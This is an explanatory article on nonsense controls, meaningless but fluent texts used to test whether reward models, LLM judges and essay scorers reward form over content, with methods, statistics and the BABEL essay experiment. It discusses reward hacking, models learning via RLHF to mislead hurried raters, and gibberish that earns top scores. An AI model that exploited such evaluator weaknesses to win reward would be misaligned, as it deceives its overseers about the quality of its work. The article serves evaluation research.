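# Nonsense controls: testing whether learned evaluators reward fluency over content

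## Learned evaluators, fluency and the idea of a null control

A nonsense control is a meaningless text that a researcher places among real answers to see how a learned evaluator scores it. A learned evaluator is any trained model that scores or ranks texts. An evaluator that judges content should rank the nonsense last. If the nonsense scores well, the evaluator is responding to something other than content, most likely form.

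Learned evaluators come in several types. The oldest are essay scorers, which are trained on essays marked by human examiners. A reward model gives a response a single score and is trained on preference data, which records which of two responses someone preferred. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, with or without scoring the whole. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text, compare two texts or attach a label. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) define reward models and judges as functions. The reward model takes a question and one response and returns a real number. The judge takes a question and two responses and returns 0 or 1 to indicate its choice. Averaging those choices over many questions gives one system's win rate against another.

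Developers use these evaluators to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, to score benchmarks whose open-ended questions have no answer key, and to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects human judgements, trains a reward model to imitate them, and then adjusts a second model so that its outputs earn more reward. An evaluator's flaws do the most damage when it is used for training. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that the second model will exploit any accidental pattern the reward model has picked up, so the reward rises while quality stays the same or falls. This is usually called reward hacking.

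Fluency here means how well formed and natural a text is, whatever it says. Content means what the text says and whether that answers the task. A single overall score mixes the two, but a judge can be asked to score one without the other. For example, a prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells the judge to score only fluency, ignore false or implausible claims, and mark down text that is garbled or hard to read.

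### Fitting a reward model to pairs

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Each competitor has a strength r, and the chance that a beats b depends on the gap between their strengths:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal strengths give a win probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. In a reward model, the competitors are responses to the same prompt. A neural network computes each response's strength r from the text of the prompt and response, so it can score texts that nobody has compared. The loss for each training pair is −log P(winner beats loser), and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

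The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities. A raw reward of 3.2 for a page of nonsense is therefore meaningless until a researcher compares it with the scores of real answers to the same prompt, as the usual measures do.

The formula also affects which cues the network learns. Each pair pulls on the score gap with a force of 1 − P, the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong order. This force falls from 0.5 when the pair is tied to about 0.05 when the winner leads by 3. A cue that separates winners from losers early in training therefore uses up much of the training signal, leaving less for cues that are harder to extract.

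### Why fluency can stand in for content

A toy reward model scores text as r = u × fluency + v × content, with weights u and v. In ordinary training pairs, fluency and content tend to go together, since a more capable writer (or model) usually produces the answer that is both better phrased and more correct. Suppose, as the extreme case, that the winner leads by exactly one point on both qualities in every pair. The reward gap is then always u + v, so a model with u = 2 and v = 0 fits the data exactly as well as one with u = 0 and v = 2, and more pairs of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A pair that does distinguish them is a polished paragraph that makes no claim (fluency 1, content 0) and a clumsy but correct answer (fluency 0, content 1). The first model scores the empty paragraph two points higher, while the second scores the correct answer two points higher.

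Wu and colleagues noticed that in the mathematics items of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the correct response always put its final answer in a typeset box and the incorrect one always put it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so the models had not relied on the format alone, but a good part of their apparent skill at mathematics came from recognizing the layout.

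The other source of trouble is the people who supply the labels. Readers notice fluency at once, but they have to look facts up to check them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) is still the most direct study of how this affects ratings. The researchers collected 900 outputs, from four language models plus the datasets' reference answers, for three tasks: summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much the overall score drops when a given error is present.

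Refusing to answer lowered ratings by 0.95 of a point, bad formatting by 0.76, irrelevance by 0.60, repetition by 0.53, a factual error by 0.35, and misrepresenting the material in the request by 0.21. Raters therefore did penalise errors of content, but by well under half as much as a refusal. Fluency errors received a weight of zero, but they occurred in under 1% of outputs, so the regression had almost no disfluent text from which to estimate their effect. A reward model trained on answers like these would likewise have hardly any examples of bad prose, and none of good prose without content.

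In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. The researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. Excluding refusals, the factual-error rates were as follows.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers' error rate | Researchers' error rate |
|---|---|---|
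| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though the correlation doesn't establish which influenced the other. This evidence is limited because the researchers concede that their own marking is not strictly unbiased, the models date from 2023, and assertiveness is related to fluency but not the same thing.

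Hurry may explain some of this. Raters in the study earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of outputs, at a median rate above £13 an hour, which suggests they spent about a minute and a half on each pair. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) set explicit limits of three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and ten minutes to judge a program. It compared the same model before and after RLHF. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Every rater worked under a time limit, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of hurry. The first of those reward models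 had learned from people who judged without any time limit, which suggests that giving raters more time does not by itself produce a safe reward.

Other studies of raters suggest the same. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated density and the number of references as signs of a good answer, whether or not the references were credible. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies are biased in particular directions, so they do not simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data.

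### Do the models exaggerate the raters' tastes?

A reward model could copy its raters' weaknesses without adding any of its own. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they built 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair showed signs of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded).

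The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A strong preference for a feature did not always lead to disagreement. The models chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those cases. The reward models' disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness. Vagueness is the feature closest to nonsense, since a vague answer in this study makes many broad claims and few specific ones.

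The training data showed a milder form of the same bias. In 2,500 pairs from the collection behind all four reward models, when only one answer had list structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Averaged over the five features, the exaggerated trait correlated with the reward model's choice at +0.36 and with the human choice on the same pairs at −0.12. These averages come from small samples in which the traits were artificially exaggerated. The researchers' fix is more persuasive evidence because it resembles the solution to the toy example. They added training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature and the winner did not. Disagreement with humans then fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but disagreement rose slightly for structure and flattery.

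In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users choose between two anonymous chatbot answers. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for presentation. With the identity of the chatbot and a dozen other features held constant, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same lead in variety of vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. Bold text may sway voters, or better answers may contain more worth emphasising. Zilinskas and colleagues say that they cannot tell which from their data, and that finding out would take an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

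### From negative controls to null controls

A null control is an extreme form of that experiment. It fixes the useful content at nothing and leaves the presentation in place.

The idea of a null control comes from the negative control in experimental science, a sample that should give no signal. A laboratory that tests swabs for a virus also runs a tube of pure water through the same steps, and if the water comes back positive, the procedure is at fault. Researchers who work with patient records apply the same idea to outcomes. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a study of two immunotherapy regimens for liver cancer, used knee osteoarthritis as its negative control because the treatment should not affect it. A higher rate in one group would have meant that the groups differed in some way besides the drugs, or that the records were at fault.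 Political scientists and economists use a similar method called a placebo test, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as a check for an association that should be absent. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* adds that researchers should state the expected source and direction of the bias before looking at the result, a rule that also applies well to text.

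For text, a null control is an input with nothing a sound evaluator should reward, so the researcher knows the right score in advance. There are five main kinds. The examples below all respond to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?"

| Kind of null control | Example | What is left to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or constant reply | "Thank you, I am happy to help with that," sent to every prompt | Politeness, or nothing at all |
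| Random-word text | "Orbit until cheese the seven borrowed quickly window" | Vocabulary and length |
| Grammatical nonsense | "The Moon's patience is a ladder whose rungs agree in principle." | Grammar, tone and a word from the prompt |
| Fluent but off-topic text | An accurate paragraph on pruning roses | Grammar and true statements |
| Real answer with the question removed | "We see varying amounts of its sunlit half," with the prompt left blank | Everything except a task to fulfil |

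Strictly speaking, only random-word text and grammatical nonsense are nonsense controls. The other controls are useful alongside them because each removes something different from the answer. An evaluator that rejects random words but accepts grammatical nonsense is responding to sentence structure. One that rejects both but accepts the off-topic text about roses can tell sense from gibberish, but does not check the answer against the prompt.

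Human raters handle the roses easily. Hosking and colleagues planted such answers as an attention check, pairing a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it down for factual errors, which it had no special reason to contain. The same study's raters flagged only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did, so success on this control is compatible with poor fact-checking. (Grammatical nonsense with a literary air is harder for people, who sometimes like it.)

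The right score is less certain for some of the five kinds than for others. A constant reply can be correct by accident, as a fixed refusal is when the prompt asks for something dangerous. A worked solution shown without its question may still contain an arithmetic error that a careful reader could catch, so ranking such solutions slightly better than chance is not necessarily a flaw in an evaluator.

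## How to build and score a nonsense control

Building a nonsense control takes seven steps. The researcher chooses the ranking task, writes the nonsense, makes a shuffled copy, adds both texts unlabelled to the pool of real answers, randomises the order of the answers, repeats the test over many prompts, and has people confirm that the texts mean nothing. Most of the effort goes into making the nonsense resemble the real answers in everything but meaning, because any other difference could explain the score.

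### The task and the texts

The task should match what the evaluator normally does. For example, a reward model that normally picks among chatbot answers should receive chatbot answers, with the usual prompt format and settings. The prompts should have answers that a reader can recognise as right or wrong. A request for a surreal poem is unsuitable because meaningless text might satisfy it.

Each prompt needs a strong real answer and a weak but sincere one that is clumsy but gets something right. The four invented texts below each respond to "Why does the Moon have phases?" in 18 words.

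| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Strong answer | "The Moon reflects sunlight. As it circles the Earth, we see more or less of its bright half." |
| Weak but sincere answer | "i think its becuase the sun only lights up one side an we see diferent bits of it" |
| Grammatical nonsense | "The Moon persuades sunlight. As it borrows the Earth, we fold more or less of its patient corner." |
| Shuffled twin | "Of patient it the. Or borrows Moon less corner, sunlight as more persuades its Earth the we fold." |

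The nonsense answer is the strong answer with five words replaced, so it keeps the same length, punctuation and sentence structure. It also keeps the topic words "Moon", "sunlight" and "Earth".

Linguists automated this kind of substitution before reward models existed. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), a test of whether language models track grammatical agreement, replaced each content word (a noun, verb, adjective, adverb, numeral or name) with a random one of the same part of speech and inflection, and kept function words such as "the" and "of". The procedure ignored which verbs can take an object, so it also produced strings like "it stays the shuttle". *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) allowed a replacement only if the new word had occurred elsewhere in the same syntactic context. In a small comparison, annotators rated up to 87% of the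 resulting sentences grammatical, compared with up to 38% for the older method. Grammaticality matters here because an evaluator that rejects a control for its bad grammar will appear to have detected that it is meaningless.

O'Neill, Parke and colleagues (2020) also matched the vocabulary in *Development and Validation of Sentences Without Semantic Context*. For hearing tests, they wanted sentences in which a listener could not guess a muffled word from its neighbours. They took lists of 25 ordinary sentences, used a computer to shuffle the words within each word class, and put them back into the original sentence structures. Then they checked tense and plurals by hand and redrew any word that broke agreement. One list that included "The dark cloud covered the sky" gave "The chicken movie climbed the son." Each nonsense list has the same keywords and structures as its source list.

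This recipe needs a small change for answers about a single subject. Shuffling the nouns of the strong answer above could easily produce "The Earth circles the Moon", which is false but meaningful. It is safer to draw the replacement words from answers to unrelated prompts and leave a few topic words in place.

### What each match rules out

Matching length ensures that the nonsense doesn't win because it is longer or lose because it is shorter. Both are plausible, since the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the padded version of an answer 60.1% of the time, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that LLM judges of search results tend to give short passages lower scores even when the meaning is the same.

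Matching layout rules out lists, headings and bold text as explanations, but length has to be matched too, because the effect of layout can change with length. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) showed three LLM judges the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet in front. GLM-5.2 chose the bulleted version about 90% of the time when the answer was one or two words long, but 65% of the time when it had 16 words or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it 24% of the time for the shortest English answers and 43% for the shortest Turkish ones, but 81% for long Turkish ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose it. Correcting for layout with a figure measured on short answers could therefore adjust scores in the wrong direction.

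Topic words matter because an evaluator may reward any text that repeats the prompt's vocabulary. Nonsense without that vocabulary could lose only because it lacks the matching words, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the evaluator detects meaning. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, isolated this cue by inserting search queries into irrelevant passages and into passages of random words from the Brown corpus. They inserted the query either whole or with its words scattered, which separates the effect of an intact phrase from that of the vocabulary alone. A nonsense control can likewise have one version that includes the topic words and another that replaces them.

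A less obvious difference is who wrote the text. If a language model wrote the nonsense and people wrote the real answers, the evaluator may be responding to the model's phrasing. One remedy, suggested by the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, is to have the same model rewrite the real answers with instructions to preserve their content.

Matching on length alone is common but not enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features at once, so a model that can't use length can still use the others.

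### The shuffled twin

Even when nonsense is well matched, a high score could come from its grammar or its vocabulary. A shuffled twin of the nonsense text separates the two because it contains exactly the same words in random order, with the punctuation in the same places. If both texts score well, the evaluator is probably rewarding the words or the length rather than the sentence structure.

Two experiments on how the brain processes language suggest refinements to this control. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* degraded 12-word sentences by swapping neighbouring words one, three, five or seven times. A random swap can undo the previous one, so the researchers checked the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, to confirm that each sentence had changed. Texts degraded in steps like these would show whether an evaluator's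 score falls gradually or drops sharply at the first fault. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* used 192 items, each in four versions: intact, backward, grammatical nonsense, and "Jabberwocky", which has invented words in a real grammatical frame. Comparing versions of the same item cancels out that item's peculiarities, which is also a reason to make a new nonsense text and twin for every prompt.

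### Running the comparison

The nonsense and its twin should enter the pool with the same formatting and identifier style as the real answers. The instructions to an LLM judge should not mention that some texts may be meaningless, because that warning makes the task easier than the one the judge does in use. The other texts in the pool can affect the scores of a judge that sees several at once, but not those of a reward model, which scores each text separately.

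Order also matters for judges that compare texts side by side. A judge that always chose the first text would give a null win rate of 100% if the nonsense always came first, 0% if it always came second, and 50% if the researcher ran both orders. The judge would have ignored the texts in all three cases, so it helps to report the two orders separately as well as together. Ballı's bullet experiment used a single fixed order, so a preference for one position may account for part of its figures.

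Repeating the test over many prompts shows whether a result depends on one unrepresentative question. The wording of the judge's instructions is worth varying too. Alaofi and colleagues ran every test with three sets of instructions and averaged the errors, because practitioners word their instructions differently.

### Do people agree that it is nonsense?

The researcher should finish this check before looking at the evaluator's scores, so that the scores can't influence which texts are kept in the control. The check is easy to skip because the texts look meaningless to the person who wrote them.

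Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, show that a writer can misjudge whether a sentence is nonsense. They took 200 sentences from five collections of implausible, impossible or nonsensical sentences and asked crowdworkers to rate them from 1 ("Nonsensical") to 7 ("Makes Sense"). The workers classed only 45.5% as purely nonsensical, and because ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale, that figure probably includes some ratings above 1. When the workers saw each sentence after a short context written by a language model, the share fell to 24.5%. Both workers who rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" without context gave it a 1, but its rating rose to 6 after a context in which lightning made the figures in a portrait appear to run.

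Those contexts were written to make the sentences meaningful, and an ordinary prompt is not. But an evaluator still sees the nonsense below a question, so raters should see it that way too. Each text needs several raters because the correlation between raters' scores was only 0.164, where 1 means identical rankings, so two people will often disagree about the same sentence. A workable rule is to collect several ratings on the 7-point scale, ask separately whether the text is grammatical, and discard any text whose average rating for sense exceeds a limit fixed in advance. O'Neill and colleagues used a different check. They deleted one keyword from each sentence and asked people to guess it. If readers can easily recover the word, the surrounding words still carry some meaning.

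### Four measures

The right measure depends on what the evaluator produces.

| Measure | Suitable evaluator | Calculation | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null win rate | Reward models and pairwise judges | Wins for the null ÷ comparisons with a real answer, with a tie as half a win | 0% |
| Rank of the null | Any evaluator that orders a pool | Position of the null, averaged over prompts | Last |
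| Mean absolute error | Evaluators with a fixed scale | Average distance between the evaluator's score and the known right score | 0 |
| False positive rate | Yes/no evaluators | Nulls accepted ÷ nulls shown | 0% |

If the pool contains both a nonsense text and a twin, a null counts as "last" when it ranks below every real answer, because only one of the two can rank at the bottom.

Alaofi and colleagues used mean absolute error because their judges labelled passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and every null should have received a 0. The error is then the average label, which can hide how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose one judge gives a 3 to 20 of 100 nulls and a 0 to the rest, while another gives a 1 to 60 of them and a 0 to the rest. Both have an error of 0.6. If labels of 2 and 3 count as "relevant", a common conversion for this scale, the first judge has a false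 positive rate of 20% and the second has a rate of 0%.

A false positive rate should also be reported with the share of real answers that the evaluator accepts, because an evaluator that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless.

Missing scores should have their own line in the results. Alaofi and colleagues excluded labels that their software could not parse. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, these made up 20% of the labels on random passages containing a query. If a judge replied that a passage made no sense, the reply would be correct but unparsable, and excluding such replies would overstate how often the judge accepts nonsense.

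### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives the following scores to four texts like those in the first table. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Strong answer | 3.0 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 1.5 |
| Weak but sincere answer | 1.0 |
| Shuffled twin | −1.5 |

The nonsense ranks second of four. The Bradley-Terry formula converts score gaps into win probabilities. The nonsense trails the strong answer by 1.5 points, so it should win 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 18% of the time. It leads the weak answer by 0.5 points, so it should win that comparison 62% of the time. The shuffled twin trails the weak answer by 2.5 points and should win 8% of the time.

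These percentages are the model's estimates of how often a human rater would choose the nonsense. If a developer uses the model to pick the answer with the higher score, the nonsense for this prompt always loses to the strong answer and beats the weak one. A null win rate can be either the average of the probabilities or the share of outright wins over many prompts. The two can differ a great deal, so anyone publishing a null win rate should state which one it is.

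The gaps also show how much the model rewards grammar and content. The nonsense and its twin have the same words, so the 3.0-point gap between them measures the effect of grammar. The strong answer and the nonsense have the same length, layout and sentence structure, so the 1.5-point gap between them measures the effect of content, which is half that of grammar.

That calculation assumes that grammar adds the same amount to any text, which may be false. Shuffling the strong answer as well would test this. If the reward again fell by about 3 points, the assumption would be reasonable. The 1.5 points may also overstate the value of content, since "persuades sunlight" is a rare combination of words and the model may give rare combinations lower scores whatever they mean.

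Comparing the nonsense with the weak answer is more informative than comparing it with the strong one. The strong answer matches the nonsense in form and has better content, so a model needs to give content only a little weight to rank the two correctly. The weak answer has better content but worse form, like the clumsy but correct answer in the earlier toy example, and the nonsense has a 62% chance of beating it. The twin, which has the same words in ungrammatical order, has only an 8% chance, so the weak answer is not so bad that anything would beat it.

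In practice, nonsense is also likely to compete with weak answers. On a hard prompt, a model in training may produce clumsy partial attempts but no strong answers, and a reward that favours polished nonsense would then teach it to stop trying to answer. The weak answer still has to get something right, because preferring harmless nonsense to a dangerous falsehood would not be much of a fault.

### How many comparisons are enough?

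A null that wins no comparisons may still have a true win rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wins in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 comparisons and 10% for 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Even 1% may be too high for a developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer out of many.

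The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails here because it uses the observed rate for p, so zero wins produce an error bar of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in standard software. For 6 null wins in 300 comparisons (2%), the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. For no wins, its upper limit is 1.3%, slightly above the 3/n bound because the interval is two-sided.

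All of these figures assume independent comparisons, and a typical experiment breaks that assumption. Ten comparisons on one prompt share the same question and often the same nonsense text, so they tend to come out alike. A standard correction from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests, divides the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

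Here m is the number of comparisons per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 300 comparisons come from 30 prompts with ten each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The sample is then equivalent to about 55 independent comparisons, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If ρ is 1, the sample is equivalent to only 30 independent comparisons, and the bound is about 10%.

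If the null never wins, ρ cannot be estimated because every outcome is identical. The cautious choice is then to count prompts instead of comparisons, so a researcher who wants the 1% bound needs 300 prompts. When there are some wins, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups of related items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that corrected standard errors on popular benchmarks can be more than three times the uncorrected ones, and recommends publishing the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

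### When the test texts are faulty

A larger sample does not help if the texts are not what the researcher thinks they are. Ballı's paper is mainly about such a mistake. Ballı tested whether LLM judges could tell a correct answer from a made-up one in Turkish and English. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, and language models wrote the Turkish ones. On Turkish pairs written by DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 chose the correct answer about 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The 32-point gap made GLM-5.2 look weaker in Turkish.

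The finding held up under every check Ballı tried. It appeared with 50 items and remained with 500. Technical reports on GLM's training data suggested a plausible cause, which was that the model was trained on little text in languages other than Chinese and English. In a controlled swap, GLM scored 61% on items written by DeepSeek and 100% on items written by Gemini, so Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's items in particular.

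Ballı then read the items and found that DeepSeek's answers had been cut to about two words. The program limited every model reply to five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which was enough for a judge replying "A" or "B" but not for writing false answers. Of the supposed false answers, 81.0% were the beginnings of polite openers such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. Gemini's answers went through separate code without that limit. When Ballı gave the writing step its own limit of 300 tokens, the false answers averaged 20 words and GLM's score on them rose to 100%.

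Truncation could bias a nonsense control in either direction. If it shortened the nonsense, the evaluator might reject it for being short and appear to pass. If it cut off the real answers, the evaluator might prefer untruncated nonsense and appear to fail. Truncation is more likely when the judge or writer model reasons before replying, because the hidden reasoning can use up the token limit before the visible answer begins.

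Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every condition before calculating anything, and reporting their average length and the share that are malformed. The sample size comes from the equation behind the 3/n bound. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, while if 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44. The evidence for this advice is one fault in one researcher's program, and Ballı concedes that the English benchmark was never read this way.

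Some faults can be found without anyone reading the text. Ballı also set out to make 50 false sentences by changing a number in a true one, deliberately left 20 unchanged, and caught all 20 by comparing each sentence with its original. For nonsense made by substitution, a similar check can confirm that the function words are unchanged and that every word marked for replacement differs. For a shuffled twin, a program can sort the words of both texts alphabetically and confirm that the lists are identical while the original orders differ. Nonsense that a language model writes from scratch has no original to compare with, so someone has to read it.

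## Nonsense essays and shuffled sentences, before language-model judges

Researchers gave nonsense to automated essay scorers years before anyone used a language model as a judge. Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s, when its pioneer, Ellis Page, accepted that a computer could not tell whether a student's words were well chosen. But it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and Page expected students with better diction to use more of these uncommon words.

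Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that commercial scorers still worked this way fifty years later. His main example is e-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed and uses on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. E-rater estimated the quality of the vocabulary from the rarity and length of the words, and the essay's development and organisation from the number and length of its parts. A linear regression added up these and other features:

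score = b₀ + b₁ × word rarity + b₂ × word length + b₃ × organisation + …

ETS chose the feature weights that brought the predicted scores closest to human marks on a large set of student essays. None of these features measures whether an essay makes sense. Perelman compares them to a wall of books in someone's house, which usually means that the owner reads, although a decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

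ETS had already looked for this weakness in 2001, when its researchers asked experts in writing and language technology to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that the experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and that repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough to get an inflated score.

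### The BABEL experiment

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator. It turns one to three keywords into an essay of random, meaningless sentences built from grammatical templates and full of long, rare words. E-rater gave 6 out of 6, the top score, to an essay that includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" and errors such as "a affirmation" and "enlightenmented".

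The team tried four scorers: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, from the online-course provider edX. Perelman reports high scores from all four. Pearson had refused him access to a fifth, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

The detailed marks come from an ETS practice site that scored GRE essays with e-rater alone. *BABEL Generator*, Perelman's web page about the project, lists the scores and lengths of 38 essays, sorted by length below.

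| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The essays' average mark is 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. If gibberish should get a 1, the mean absolute error is 4.3 points out of a possible 5. Perelman made the longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs, and these essays tended to get higher marks. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got a zero for exceeding the length limit. Some of the essays received automatic praise from the site for taking "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

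Perelman's experiment showed that an essay could get full marks from e-rater without making sense. It was an incomplete nonsense control, though, because he did not submit weak but sincere essays to the same site or shuffle the BABEL text. The scores therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of sentence structure from that of vocabulary and length.

### ETS's answer

The testing industry classes BABEL as a "construct-irrelevant response strategy", a way of raising a score without showing more of the skill being tested, as opposed to writing in good faith. Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, point out that no student is likely to produce anything so incoherent in an exam, and that a human rater would also see it. The GRE averages e-rater's score with a human's, and when the two disagree, a second human score replaces e-rater's. The researchers also accept that developers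 cannot foresee every trick and that they rely partly on critics to find them.

They proposed adding to the warnings, or "advisories", that e-rater already attached to suspicious essays, such as off-topic or repetitive ones. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty in the e-rater*, had found that some of these warnings were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and human raters would score differently.

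To build the new warning, Cahill and colleagues took 100 prompts from five writing tasks and generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and issued no warnings. A 2016 version with new features for grammaticality and coherence gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but scores did not change on a task that required summarising two sources.

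The researchers then gathered a similar number of good-faith essays, chosen to have about the same distribution of e-rater scores and prompts as the BABEL essays. They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a majority vote among many decision trees, to separate the two groups using e-rater's scoring features. The classifier made no errors on 41,260 essays held back for testing.

Next they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how often it would wrongly flag a genuine essay. It flagged 90, or 0.02%. The paper's abstract gives 76, which is the count for one task. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1 and given one a score of 2, so none of the flagged essays had been rated as good.

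### Does a detector repair the scorer?

The detector used the same features as the scorer but flagged the BABEL essays that the scorer rewarded. The scorer, a regression, added marks for rare words no matter how many an essay contained. In each of the five tasks, every BABEL essay had a higher value on the vocabulary feature than any student essay, so the detector, a random forest, could use that feature to tell them apart.

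The detector therefore detects BABEL's style more than nonsense. Cahill and colleagues observe that "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense when it becomes "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?" They do not report trying the detector on essays reworded this way, which would be the obvious next control.

They did try a more general measure, called lexical-semantic cohesion. It represents each content word in an essay as a list of numbers learned from news text, measures the similarity of every pair, and averages the results. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, and student essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four of the tasks but overlapped considerably on the summary task. This measure is closer to content because it checks whether the words belong to related subjects. But an average over all pairs does not depend on word order,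 so shuffling all the words in a good essay would not change its cohesion score.

Perelman replied that the detector was "a solution in search of a problem", because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He worried that students could memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and e-rater would still reward them. The evidence on that is mixed. When ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Other ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, and suggested memorised passages as one possible reason. On ordinary essays, the fault is probably milder than the BABEL results suggest. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 comparison in which e-rater overvalued organisation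 and development but undervalued content only occasionally.

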